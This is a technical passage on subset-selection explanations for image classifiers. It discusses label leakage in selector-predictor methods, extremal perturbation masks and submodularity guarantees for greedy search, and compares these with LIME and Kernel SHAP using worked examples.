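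Their test, EVAL-X, also evaluates a selector with a separate network that cannot have learned the selector's code. It trains this network on images in which each pixel is visible with probability one half, independently of the image. The pattern of visible pixels then carries no information about the class, so the network has to learn from the pixel values. The trained network then classifies images from the pixels that a selector has chosen.

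The remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks in the same way and trains the selector using that predictor. Because the predictor never learns from the selector's choices, it cannot learn to infer the label from which features were selected. REAL-X penalises the number of selected features instead of fixing k. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation but trains the two networks jointly, and tested INVASE, an earlier joint method that also penalises the number of selected features.

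| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, k = 1 | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. Part of this fall may instead come from how EVAL-X is trained, since its training images have about 392 of the 784 pixels visible and almost never just one. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is better evidence that separate training helps, because that is the main difference between the two methods. But the test still favours REAL-X, because its predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X.

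As a more independent check, two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, and L2X came last with 3.57. REAL-X therefore chose regions useful to a radiologist, but a particular classifier may rely on different ones. In these experiments the networks learned to predict the labels in the data rather than the output of an existing classifier.

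A selector that encodes information in its choice of features can also leave out a feature that matters in every case. Suppose the sign of one feature decides whether the label depends on feature group A or group B. The selector can pick the relevant group, and the predictor can infer the sign from that choice, so the deciding feature never has to be selected. On three artificial datasets of this kind, L2X selected the deciding feature in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it. In a similar test, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026, *Hide&Seek*) found rates of about 58% for L2X and 100% for REAL-X.

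*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) formally defines label leakage. A selector leaks the label if, once the values of the chosen features are known, learning that the selector chose them changes the probability of the label. In the single-pixel example, the pixel's value implies very little about the digit, but the fact that the selector picked that pixel nearly determines it.

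Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training and change the fill value instead. Their method replaces hidden features with random draws from those features' values across the dataset, so the predictor cannot easily detect what is hidden. At the median, it selected the deciding number in all cases. Training and explanation together took 5 seconds, compared with 3 for L2X and 76 for REAL-X. On MNIST 3s and 8s, only this method and REAL-X consistently marked the places on the left where an 8 has ink and a 3 has none, although this comparison relied on looking at examples.

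The protection is less certain for photographs. The method draws each feature's replacement separately, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so random replacements would look like noise that a predictor could learn to spot. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in artificial datasets with strongly correlated features, but those datasets had only 11 features.

### Extremal perturbations: a smooth mask of fixed area

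The choice of regions can act as a code for the class only if a predictor can learn that code. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) has no such predictor, because it optimises a mask for each image against the original classifier, which stays unchanged.

The mask m gives every pixel a value from 0, fully blurred, to 1, unchanged. For a chosen share a of the image, the problem is:

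maximise Φ(m ⊗ x) over all smooth masks m with area a,

where x is the image, m ⊗ x is the image blurred according to the mask, and Φ is the classifier's score for the class before conversion to a probability. The area a takes the place of k. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi had subtracted penalties for area and roughness from the score. Different penalty weights gave different masks, and there was no clear way to say which was right. With a fixed area, the mask depends on a single number that has an obvious meaning.

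To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with those of an ideal mask, which are zeros followed by ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. For a mask of ten pixels with a = 0.2, the ideal values are eight zeros and two ones. A mask with every value at 0.2 has the right total, but its penalty is 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6. Only a mask with two pixels fully visible and eight fully hidden has a penalty of zero. The penalty therefore pushes the mask towards the target area and towards values of 0 or 1, without specifying which pixels to keep. Its weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the optimisation, so that the final mask meets the constraint almost exactly.

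Smoothness prevents the optimisation from finding scattered patterns of pixels that raise the score without showing anything typical of the class. The method adjusts a coarse grid of values and spreads each value over nearby pixels so that it fades with distance. Where several values overlap, the pixel takes approximately the highest one. Ordinary smoothing would average them, leaving few pixels fully visible.

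Each optimisation step needs the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the mask, which is usually computed by working backwards through the network's layers. This requires the network's parameters, so the method is not strictly black-box. Each mask also takes 1,600 steps, and Fong and colleagues normally computed masks for six areas between 5% and 80% of the image, a total of 9,600 forward and backward passes per image. Greedy selection needs only 140 queries to choose five regions out of 30, but the masks can follow an object's outline more freely than superpixels can.

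They also used the six masks for the reverse problem of finding the smallest area at which the score reaches that of the whole image. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards that point. This suggests that a larger area usually adds evidence, but the test was easy to pass for many images. If a 10% mask was already enough, 5% was the only smaller area tested, so the score could not fall.

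### Selectors for current classifiers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process each as a unit. This suits region selection because a transformer can ignore a patch without needing a fill value for it. Recent selectors use this property, but few both fix k and explain an existing black-box classifier, as L2X does.

*Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) fixes the number of selected patches. One network takes a low-resolution mammogram and gives every patch location a weight, and Gumbel-top-k sampling picks exactly K patches. A second network processes these at full resolution and averages the results to represent the image. The average leaves out the patches' positions, so it is harder for the selector to signal a class by where it picks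 patches, though it could still do so by the kind of tissue it picks. The patches are part of how this model works, so they cannot explain a different classifier.

The same is true of iFAM, a two-stage transformer presented in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025). Its first stage marks the patches that belong to the object, and its second stage classifies the image using only those patches. The number of patches varies from image to image. On ImageNet, iFAM is 84.3% accurate, close to the 84.6% of DINOv2, a comparable single-stage model. iFAM does better on images with the object pasted onto a random background, scoring 91.1% to DINOv2's 87.1%. Replacing a background typical of the class with a random one lowers iFAM's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and DINOv2's by 6.0.

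These figures show that the second stage depends less on the background. They do not rule out that the first stage, which sees the whole image, encodes information in the outline of the patches it selects. Aniraj and colleagues try to limit this by also training the first stage to find coherent parts of objects.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt limit the total area of the selected regions instead of their number. Their model, P2P, selects superpixels that together cover at most a share τ of the image, and classifies the image from those alone. They chose superpixels because a selector working on single pixels can hide 80% of them with little effect on accuracy by using an evenly spaced pattern that explains nothing. During training, τ varies at random between 5% and 100%. In use, P2P raises τ step by step until the classifier is confident enough, so an easy image gets a smaller explanation than a difficult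 one.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train the classifier to produce its own explanation. They prove that finding the smallest set of features that preserves a network's label is NP-complete even with a fixed fill value, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their network outputs a label and a set of features. Training rewards it when the set alone leads to the same label and penalises large sets. The resulting explanations are quick to produce but are not guaranteed to be the smallest.

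*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate explainer, AHA, for an already trained classifier. AHA ranks all regions of an image in one pass, and the top k can serve as a subset explanation for any k. It is trained directly on the insertion and deletion scores. Because sorting has no useful gradient, the method replaces the ranking with a table that gives each region a degree of membership in every rank, with each row and column summing to one. Adding each region's memberships in the first k ranks gives a soft mask of total size k.

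AHA keeps the classifier frozen, so the classifier cannot learn a code. Training still sends gradients through the classifier, so AHA needs access to its internals, as extremal perturbations do. An optional final stage uses a few more gradient steps to fit the ranking more closely to a particular image, which adds back some of the computation per image. Because AHA learns to do well on insertion and deletion, good results on those measures are weaker evidence that it has found what the classifier relies on.

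## Mathematical results on how close greedy search comes to the best subset

Greedy selection can miss the best set of regions, but for some kinds of score, mathematicians have proved that it always reaches at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value. Several papers on image explanations cite these proofs, but classifier scores often lack the properties the proofs require.

### Why no fast method always finds the best set

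Finding the best set of at most k regions is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of regions, n. The survey *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that this is true even for submodular scores, the most tractable kind discussed below. The difficulty arises when k grows with n. If k stays at 5, checking every set takes roughly n⁵/120 queries, which is polynomial but still too many for most purposes.

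No useful guarantee is possible without some assumption about the score. Suppose one set of five regions scores 0.9 and every other set scores zero. Each zero rules out only the set just tested, so a search has to check most of the sets to have a good chance of finding the best one.

The reverse problem, finding the smallest set that keeps the classifier's label, is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that it is NP-complete. Published results differ on the complexity of a more modest problem, checking whether a given set is minimal, meaning that it keeps the label and no smaller part of it does. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, call this problem DP-complete, as does *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023). DP is the class of problems that combine an NP question, where short evidence can confirm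 a "yes", with a co-NP question, where short evidence can confirm a "no". Kelly and Chockler instead report that the problem is co-NP-complete, and credit the proof to Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*.

The co-NP result fits a fixed fill value better. One query shows whether the set keeps the label, so the only hard part is checking whether a smaller set inside it also does. Finding one such smaller set proves that the original set is not minimal. If adding regions never destroyed the label, hiding each region in turn would be enough to check this. But a real classifier can lose a label and regain it as regions are added, as in the ladybug example, so a much smaller set may keep the label even if hiding any one region changes it.

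*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* proves that knowing one minimal set of pixels doesn't make it easier to find another. Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, approximates a minimal set. The pixels it returns are certain to keep the label, but some may be unnecessary. On their test images, these sets covered 3% to 5% of the image on average.

### Submodular scores and the 63% guarantee

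A score is submodular if the marginal gain of a region never increases as the set grows. In symbols, for any set A inside a larger set B, and any region j outside both,

f(A ∪ {j}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {j}) − f(B).

Redundant evidence has diminishing returns. For example, if one wheel is already visible, a second adds less to the probability of "car" than the first did. A score is monotone if adding a region never lowers it.

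If a score is submodular, monotone and never negative, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, or about 63%. The argument is short:

1. Let OPT be the score of the best set of k regions, and S the set that greedy selection has built so far. Adding the whole best set to S would give a score of at least OPT, because the score is monotone.
2. This would close the gap of OPT − f(S). The separate gains of the added regions must sum to at least that gap, because in a submodular score regions never add more together than they do separately.
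3. There are at most k of these regions, so at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap by itself. Greedy selection takes the region with the largest gain, so it does at least as well.

After greedy search has selected k regions, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap to the best score is left. For k = 5 this is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so greedy search reaches at least 67% of the best score. As k grows, this guarantee falls towards 63% but never below it.

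The guarantee applies to the score, not to which regions are selected. In a photograph of two dogs, the regions covering one dog may score almost as high as those covering the other, so a set with a score close to the best may share no regions with the best set.

### Weak submodularity

The score for the dog photograph, as noted earlier, is not submodular. The submodularity ratio γ measures how far a monotone score departs from submodularity:

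γ = the minimum of [sum of f(L ∪ {j}) − f(L) over all j in S] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)].

Here L is a set of regions that are already visible and S is a set of regions to add. Both sets have at most k members. The numerator is the sum of the gains in score from adding each region in S to L separately, and the denominator is the gain from adding them all together. If γ is at least 1, the gain from adding regions together is never more than the sum of their separate gains. A score with γ between 0 and 1 is called weakly submodular.

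For the dog photograph with k = 2, the minimum occurs when the body and grass are visible and the ear and muzzle are added. The body and grass score 0.33. Adding only the ear raises the score to 0.37, and adding only the muzzle raises it to 0.40, so the separate gains are 0.04 and 0.07, a total of 0.11. Adding both raises the score to 0.95, a gain of 0.62, so γ is 0.11/0.62, or about 0.18.

The 63% argument still works with γ, except that each greedy step closes only γ/k of the gap. Das and Kempe used this to prove that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score, according to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026). For the dog photograph, the guarantee is 16% of the best score of 0.85, or 0.14. Greedy selection reaches 0.38, which is well above the guarantee but less than half of the best score.

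*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that no algorithm limited to a polynomial number of queries can improve on greedy selection's guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) for every monotone score with ratio γ. If methods such as CoPAIR and TRACE do better than greedy selection, it must be because real classifiers have some helpful structure beyond weak submodularity.

The ratio γ also depends on the scale of the score. For the dog photograph, replacing the probability with its logarithm, shifted so that the blank image scores zero, raises γ from 0.18 to 0.29. Greedy selection still chooses the same regions, because taking logarithms doesn't change which set scores highest at each step, but its guarantee can change.

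Computing γ for a real image is usually impractical. With 30 regions and k = 5, the definition involves about 53 million sets of up to ten regions, far more than the number of five-region sets that an exhaustive search for the best one would check. But any single choice of L and S gives an upper limit on γ, so a few queries can show that the guarantee is weak, though they cannot show that it is strong.

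### What STREAK and randomised greedy selection guarantee

STREAK, the one-pass algorithm of Elenberg and colleagues, has a much weaker guarantee. On average over random orders of the regions, its score is at least

(1 − ε) · γ · (3 − e^(−γ/2) − 2√(2 − e^(−γ/2))) / 2

times the best score, where ε sets how finely STREAK spaces its thresholds. Even for a submodular score and a very small ε, this is only about 1.6%.

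The proof has two cases for a copy of the procedure with a suitable target τ. If the copy often reaches its target, its average score is high enough. If it often falls short, its set never fills up in those runs, so it has room for any useful region that arrives. Because the order is random, the next region from the best set is equally likely to be any of those still to come, which gives a lower bound on that region's average gain. The guarantee comes from the worst balance between the two cases.

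Elenberg and colleagues attribute the low figure to looseness in their analysis. When the score is submodular, STREAK performs the same computation as an earlier streaming algorithm with a much better guarantee, so it must perform better than their bound guarantees.

Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee of (1 + 1/γ)^(−2) for residual random greedy, which picks at random among the top regions at each step. The table compares the three guarantees as percentages of the best possible score.

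| γ | Greedy selection | Residual random greedy (average) | STREAK (average, very small ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (submodular) | 63% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 11% | 0.28% |
| 0.18 (dog photograph) | 16% | 2.3% | 0.015% |

These guarantees don't reliably predict which algorithm will do best on a particular image. On the dog photograph, greedy selection reaches 45% of the best score, while residual random greedy averages 72%. STREAK's guaranteed score for that photograph is about 0.0001, which is below the blank image's score of 0.02, so any set of regions would satisfy the guarantee.

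The guarantee for residual random greedy also covers a wider family of rules called matroid constraints, such as allowing at most two regions from each quarter of the image. *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids* (2026) shows that under these constraints, if γ is below 1, the guarantee for ordinary greedy selection shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the size of the largest allowed set. With a plain limit of k regions, the guarantee for ordinary greedy stays above 1 − e^(−γ) however large k is.

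### Why STREAK needs a random order

Elenberg and colleagues also proved that no streaming algorithm with limited memory can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score if the items arrive in the worst possible order. Their example has k items of type u, k items of type v and a large number of dummy items that do nothing. The score of a set is

f = min(2u + 1, 2v),

where u and v are the numbers of items of each type in the set. With at most 2k items allowed, the best choice is to take every u and every v, for a score of 2k.

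If all the u items and dummies arrive first, every set of them scores zero because it contains no v items, so the algorithm cannot distinguish u items from dummies. It lacks the memory to keep them all and discards most of the u items. When the v items arrive, the number of u items left limits the score. If none are left, the score cannot exceed 1, however many v items the algorithm adds, while the best possible score for k = 5 is 10.

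This score has γ = 0.5, so it is not far from submodular. For submodular scores, streaming algorithms can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score regardless of the order in which items arrive. Ordinary greedy selection would find the best subset in this example because it can return to earlier items. It takes a v, then a u, then another v, and gains 1 each time until it has them all.

The result matters little in practice for image explanations, because the program can shuffle the superpixels first. But the u items resemble parts of an image that contribute nothing until another part is visible, and a one-pass method can discard such a part before it processes the other one.

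### Whether classifiers meet the assumptions

Elenberg and colleagues state that their score is neither monotone nor submodular in general. The guarantee for STREAK requires a monotone score, so it does not cover the image experiments in the same paper. If adding a region can lower the score, the regions' individual gains can sum to zero or less even when adding them together raises the score. In that case γ is not positive, and the formulas give no guarantee.

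Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. They study functions that measure how well a set of features preserves or changes a prediction. For a single input, these functions are in general neither monotone nor submodular. Versions that cover a model's behaviour across all inputs do have such properties, but a k-region explanation concerns only one image.

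Chen and colleagues, who introduced LIMA, claim the 63% guarantee for it. They state in their lemmas that LIMA's four-part score is submodular and monotone, provided that the added region is "contributing to model interpretation". In the proof, this roughly means that the region raises the score. The assumption excludes regions that lower the score, but it doesn't imply that gains shrink as the set grows.

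For three of the four parts, the proof assumes that each region is so small that a first-order approximation describes its effect. It then treats the difference between a region's gain in a small set and its gain in a larger one as approximately zero. Submodularity depends on the sign of this difference, so the approximation leaves submodularity unproved. The regions aren't negligible either. LIMA's bird experiments used 25 per image, and their gains must add up to the whole rise from a blank image to the full one.

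The fourth part, effectiveness, is the sum of each chosen region's distance to its nearest neighbour in the set. According to the proof, a new region reduces these distances at least as much in a larger set as in a smaller one, but this is not always true. Suppose the features of two chosen regions point in directions 90° apart. Their cosine distance is 1, so effectiveness is 2. Adding a third region halfway between them lowers effectiveness to 0.88, because each region is now only 0.29 from its nearest neighbour. If the set also contained a near-copy of each original region, 10° closer to the middle, effectiveness would start at 0.06, and adding the same new region would raise it by 0.18. The gain is therefore larger in the larger set, which violates submodularity, and negative in the smaller one, which violates monotonicity.

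The same paper reports that a few regions can make a classifier more confident than the whole image does. The class probability is therefore not monotone on those images, although the lemma is about the four-part score, not the probability.

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) repeat the claim in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*. They replace LIMA's confidence part, state without proof that the new score is monotone and submodular, and cite the 63% guarantee. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that interactions between regions may prevent a score from being exactly submodular but maintains that greedy selection remains effective.

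The gains from a greedy run can show that a score isn't submodular, with no extra computation. If the score is submodular, the gains of successive greedy steps never increase. The region chosen second would have added at least as much in the first step, but greedy search chose another region then, so the first gain must be at least as large as the second. The same reasoning applies to every later pair of steps. For the dog photograph, the gains are 0.28, 0.08, 0.54 and 0.03, so the rise at the third step shows that the score isn't submodular. A run with no such rise would not prove that the score is submodular, because it examines only a few sets.

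Gu and colleagues plot these curves for two object detectors on one image. The gains mostly shrink with Grounding DINO but mostly grow with Florence-2, which suggests that regions raise Florence-2's score more together than separately. One image is little evidence of how common each pattern is, but it is enough to show that neither detector's score is submodular on every image.

### Why the combined score cannot be submodular

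With V for the set of all regions, the combined sufficiency and necessity score that PhaseWin and similar methods maximise is

F(X) = f(X) + f(V) − f(V \ X),

where V \ X is the set of regions outside X. Gu and colleagues prove that F cannot be submodular unless it is additive, meaning that each region always adds the same amount whatever else is visible. Two of them, Hua Zhang and Xiaochun Cao, had also worked on LIMA.

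The proof starts from a symmetry. If we write out F for a set and for its complement, most terms cancel:

F(X) + F(V \ X) = 2f(V).

The sum is the same for every X. This means that whenever F(X) rises, F(V \ X) falls by the same amount. An equivalent definition of submodularity is that, for all sets A and B,

F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B).

If we apply this inequality to the complements of A and B and use the symmetry to replace each term, we get the same inequality reversed. A score that satisfies the reversed inequality is called supermodular, meaning its gains never shrink as the set grows. A submodular F is therefore also supermodular, so its gains stay constant and F is additive.

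The dog photograph shows that F is not submodular. Adding the ear to a blank image raises F by 0.63, with 0.08 from showing the ear alone and 0.55 from hiding it in the full image. Adding the ear last also raises F by 0.63, with the same two amounts in the opposite order. Every region's first and last possible gains match in this way. If F were submodular, a region's gain could never grow as other regions were added, so it would have to stay constant from first to last. But the ear adds 0.77 when it is added after the muzzle.

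If the score were additive, one could find the best subset by measuring each region once and taking the top k. The result also covers the sum of LIMA's consistency and collaboration parts, which has the same form as F. It doesn't apply directly to the full four-part score, because the confidence and effectiveness parts lack the symmetry it requires.

The combined score F can still be easier for greedy selection than f alone. For the dog photograph with k = 2, the submodularity ratio is 0.86 for F and 0.18 for f. Greedy selection on F starts with the muzzle, because hiding it damages the prediction more than hiding any other region, and then adds the ear, which gives the best pair. Gu and colleagues similarly suggest that LIMA and its successors perform well because the necessity term compensates for interactions that single-region gains miss. The necessity term would not help in the photograph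 of two dogs, where hiding either dog changes little.

### PhaseWin's replacement assumptions

In place of submodularity, Gu and colleagues assume that F is monotone and make three further assumptions:

- The regions fall into groups of related evidence, as in the proof about the number of queries. Opening a new group adds more than a small amount ε, and each later region from it adds less than ε. The gains from opening new groups are submodular.
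- Until the search has taken a region from a group, at least one region of that group remains available.
- F and f are aligned, meaning that F(X) always lies between λ₁f(X) + b₁ and λ₂f(X) + b₂ for some fixed constants.

Under the first two assumptions, the first k regions that PhaseWin selects reach a fixed fraction of the best value of F, minus a small loss that depends on ε. The fraction is close to 63% if each accepted region has nearly the largest available gain and the search discards almost nothing. If PhaseWin discards nothing but guarantees only half of the largest available gain at each step, the fraction is 41% for k = 5.

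The first assumption conflicts with the symmetry of F. If a region shares a group with at least one other, adding it to a blank image opens the group and so gains more than ε, while adding it last gains less than ε because the group is already open. These two gains are equal for F, so no group can contain more than one region. With 50 regions there must then be 50 groups, and PhaseWin's limit on the number of queries grows with the square of n, as it does for greedy selection. The two gains also limit how much the submodular part can vary, so F must be close to additive.

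The theory also allows the search to maximise f alone, which makes larger groups possible, though Gu and colleagues use the combined score in their experiments. Even with f alone, the assumption excludes regions that depend strongly on each other. The ear and muzzle cannot belong to the same group, because the second adds far more than the first. They cannot belong to different groups either, because the gain from opening a group cannot grow from 0.08 to 0.73.

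PhaseWin can be efficient even where this theory does not apply. In a test on Grounding DINO with all other settings fixed, it averaged 537 queries for 50 regions, 707 for 64 and 1,193 for 100, so the number of queries grew only slightly faster than the number of regions. This is clearer evidence than the earlier comparison, in which the settings also changed.

The alignment assumption is necessary because a high F does not guarantee a high f. Gu and colleagues demonstrate this with regions in a row and a score that counts the neighbouring pairs in which exactly one region is visible. Every set has the same score as its complement, so F is always zero and cannot guide the search. With 50 regions, a search that added them from left to right would never score above 1, while showing every other region scores 49. Some constants always satisfy the assumption, because both scores have a limited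 range, but it is useful only if b₁ and b₂ are small. Otherwise, the guaranteed value of f can be zero or negative.

### Why greedy selection can still do well

Gu and colleagues attribute the success of greedy selection mainly to how researchers measure it. The insertion score rewards an ordering that restores the prediction early, and greedy selection takes the largest available rise at each step. They also note that the score generally rises as more regions become visible. Chen and colleagues, who studied residual random greedy, say that a guarantee for random choices suggests ordinary greedy selection should do well on problems not designed to make it fail.

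These arguments explain good insertion scores better than they explain good sets of exactly k regions. On the dog photograph, greedy selection on f orders the regions as body, muzzle, ear and grass. Its insertion score is 0.64, 90% of the best possible 0.71, but its first two regions reach only 45% of the best score for a pair. The insertion score is still high because it averages over sets of every size, and the set's score recovers once greedy selection adds the ear.

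## Comparison with LIME and other surrogate models

Greedy selection and other subset searches judge a set of regions by running the classifier on it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), by Ribeiro and colleagues, instead fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one image. The two approaches can pick different regions from the same image because a surrogate measures each region's average contribution, while a subset search measures the classifier's output on a particular set.

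### How LIME explains an image

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the steps that LIME's software follows by default:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, often between 60 and 100 of them.
2. Draw 1,000 random masks. Each mask leaves each region visible with probability one half, independently of the others.
3. Fill the hidden regions with their own average colour and run the classifier on all 1,000 masked images.
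4. Give each masked image a weight for its closeness to the original. If a share v of the regions is visible, the weight is exp(−8(1 − √v)²). This is 1 for the whole image, 0.50 when half the regions are visible and 0.06 when a sixth are.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ, where zⱼ is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimises the weighted squared differences between g and the classifier's outputs, plus a small penalty on large coefficients.
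6. Show the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The original LIME paper limited the number of regions during fitting. It used Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero, to choose K regions, and then refitted the surrogate model on those regions alone. In one example, the Inception network labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). With K = 10, the explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which made the mistake look understandable.

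### Average effects and observed sets

If all masks have nearly the same weight and there are enough of them, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that each coefficient approaches a simple difference:

βⱼ = (average score with region j visible) − (average score with region j hidden),

where the averages run over all combinations of the other regions.

The dog photograph has only 16 combinations, so we can use them all. The score averages 0.578 when the muzzle is visible and 0.205 when it is hidden, so the muzzle's coefficient is 0.37. The others are 0.35 for the ear, 0.22 for the body and 0.02 for the grass. For k = 2, the surrogate therefore picks the muzzle and ear. This is the best pair, and greedy selection does not find it.

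The surrogate succeeds here because half of the masks that show the ear also show the muzzle, so the fit includes their joint effect. But the ear adds 0.54 to 0.73 when the muzzle is visible and 0.04 to 0.08 when it is not, never close to 0.35. The linear model also predicts a score of 0.63 for the pair, while the actual score is 0.85.

LIME can return the right regions without running the classifier on them alone, so the user may need one more query to learn their joint score. A subset search returns a set it has already scored, but does not show how those regions behave in other combinations. LIME's coefficients also show the regions' relative strength, and negative coefficients mark regions that count against the class. LIME uses the same default ranking for every k, so the set for k = 2 always contains the set for k = 1.

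### Redundant regions

A second invented example favours greedy selection. A photograph of a car has three regions: two similar wheels, P and P′, and a windscreen, Q. The classifier gives "car" these probabilities:

| Regions visible | f(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| one | P 0.60, P′ 0.60, Q 0.30 |
| two | PP′ 0.62, PQ 0.90, P′Q 0.90 |
| all three | 0.92 |

One wheel is strong evidence, with a score of 0.60, but adding the second wheel raises the score by only 0.02. The windscreen adds 0.30 regardless of which regions are already selected. Greedy selection therefore picks a wheel first and then the windscreen, for a total score of 0.90.

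An unweighted linear fit over all eight combinations gives each wheel a coefficient of 0.31, the average of the 0.60 it adds to the score when the other wheel is hidden and the 0.02 it adds when the other is visible. The windscreen's coefficient is 0.30, so for k = 2 the surrogate selects both wheels, which together score only 0.62. A linear model cannot represent how little the second wheel adds once the first is visible.

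| Example | Set from the linear fit | Set from greedy selection | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, k = 1 | M (0.12) | B (0.30) | B (0.30) |
| Dog, k = 2 | EM (0.85) | MB (0.38) | EM (0.85) |
| Dog, k = 3 | EMB (0.92) | EMB (0.92) | EMB (0.92) |
| Car, k = 2 | PP′ (0.62) | PQ (0.90) | PQ (0.90) |

In the car example, the coefficients of the wheels and the windscreen differ by only about 0.01, and each would vary by about that much between runs with 1,000 random masks instead of an exact average. LIME's default weights reverse the result for this three-region image. They give less weight to masks with few visible regions, which lowers each wheel's coefficient to 0.15 and leaves the windscreen's at 0.30. The weights make less difference in an image with many regions, because most masks show about half of them and so have similar weights. The failure would be clearer if the windscreen added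 only 0.20. The unweighted coefficients would then be 0.31, 0.31 and 0.20, yet a wheel and the windscreen would still score higher than two wheels, by 0.80 to 0.62.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit poorly if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the image, and suggest reporting how well it fits. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) also measures the fit for each image and interprets LIME's maps in light of it. A very poor fit is a good reason to distrust the coefficients, but a reasonable fit does not guarantee a good set of regions. The unweighted linear model explains 78% of the variation in scores for the dog and 77% for the car, but finds the best pair only for the dog.

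### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model to masked images, but with different weights and no penalty on the coefficients. As Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give it, the weight of a mask with s of n regions visible is

(n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)),

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. The formula is infinite for the blank and complete images, so the fit must match the classifier exactly on those two. The coefficients then equal Shapley values, which are each region's average marginal gain when the regions appear in random order.

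These weights give small and large sets much more influence than LIME does. With 30 regions, the sets of five together have almost twice the weight of the sets of fifteen, although there are about a thousand times fewer sets of five.

The different weights do not change the selected pairs in the two examples. The Shapley values for the dog are 0.36 for the muzzle, 0.34 for the ear, 0.21 for the body and 0.025 for the grass. For the car they are again 0.31 for each wheel and 0.30 for the windscreen. Kernel SHAP still averages over contexts, so it has the same problem with redundant regions.

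### What LIME finds in simple classifiers

Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to analyse exactly. One is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If hidden regions are black, a region that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape extends over p regions and the mask weights are nearly equal, each of those regions gets about 1/2^(p−1) and the others get about 0. A region gets this coefficient even if it contains only a small part of the shape.

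Greedy selection would do badly on the same detector. If a shape is split over three regions, no single region or pair raises the score above zero, so the first two greedy steps can't distinguish these regions from the others. LIME gives each of the three regions a coefficient of about 0.25 and would return all three for k = 3.

This advantage shrinks as the shape is spread over more regions. If a shape is split over ten regions, only one random mask in 1,024 shows all of it. A run with 1,000 masks would have a 38% chance of never showing the whole shape, in which case every coefficient would be zero.

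For a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number and adds the results, a region's coefficient is the change in output when its pixels replace the fill value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had already shown that LIME recovers meaningful features from linear functions, but that poor parameter choices can make it miss important ones.

Real networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with a linear approximation based on integrated gradients, a method that averages the classifier's gradient along a straight path from the filled-in image to the original. On 1,000 photographs per network, they measured the overlap between the two methods' top five regions using the Jaccard index, the number of shared regions divided by the number of distinct regions in the two sets combined. The index was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121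 and 0.35 for Inception V3, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. A value of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared regions out of five. A linear approximation therefore partly predicts LIME's choices for these networks, but neither method's regions were checked against the best-scoring set.

Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of masks grows. However, their bound on the number of masks needed contains a factor of e⁶⁴ (about 6 × 10²⁷) at the default settings, so it does not guarantee convergence in a run with 1,000 masks.

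### Why LIME rarely tests small sets

LIME returns about five regions, but the random masks it samples almost never leave so few visible. With 30 regions, a mask leaves five or fewer visible about once in 6,200 draws, so a run with 1,000 masks has an 85% chance of containing no such mask. With 50 regions, the chance falls to about one in 475 million per mask. LIME would also give any such mask a low weight.

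LIME's default software decides separately whether to show each region. The original LIME paper instead describes drawing the number of visible regions at random and then choosing the regions, which would regularly produce small sets.

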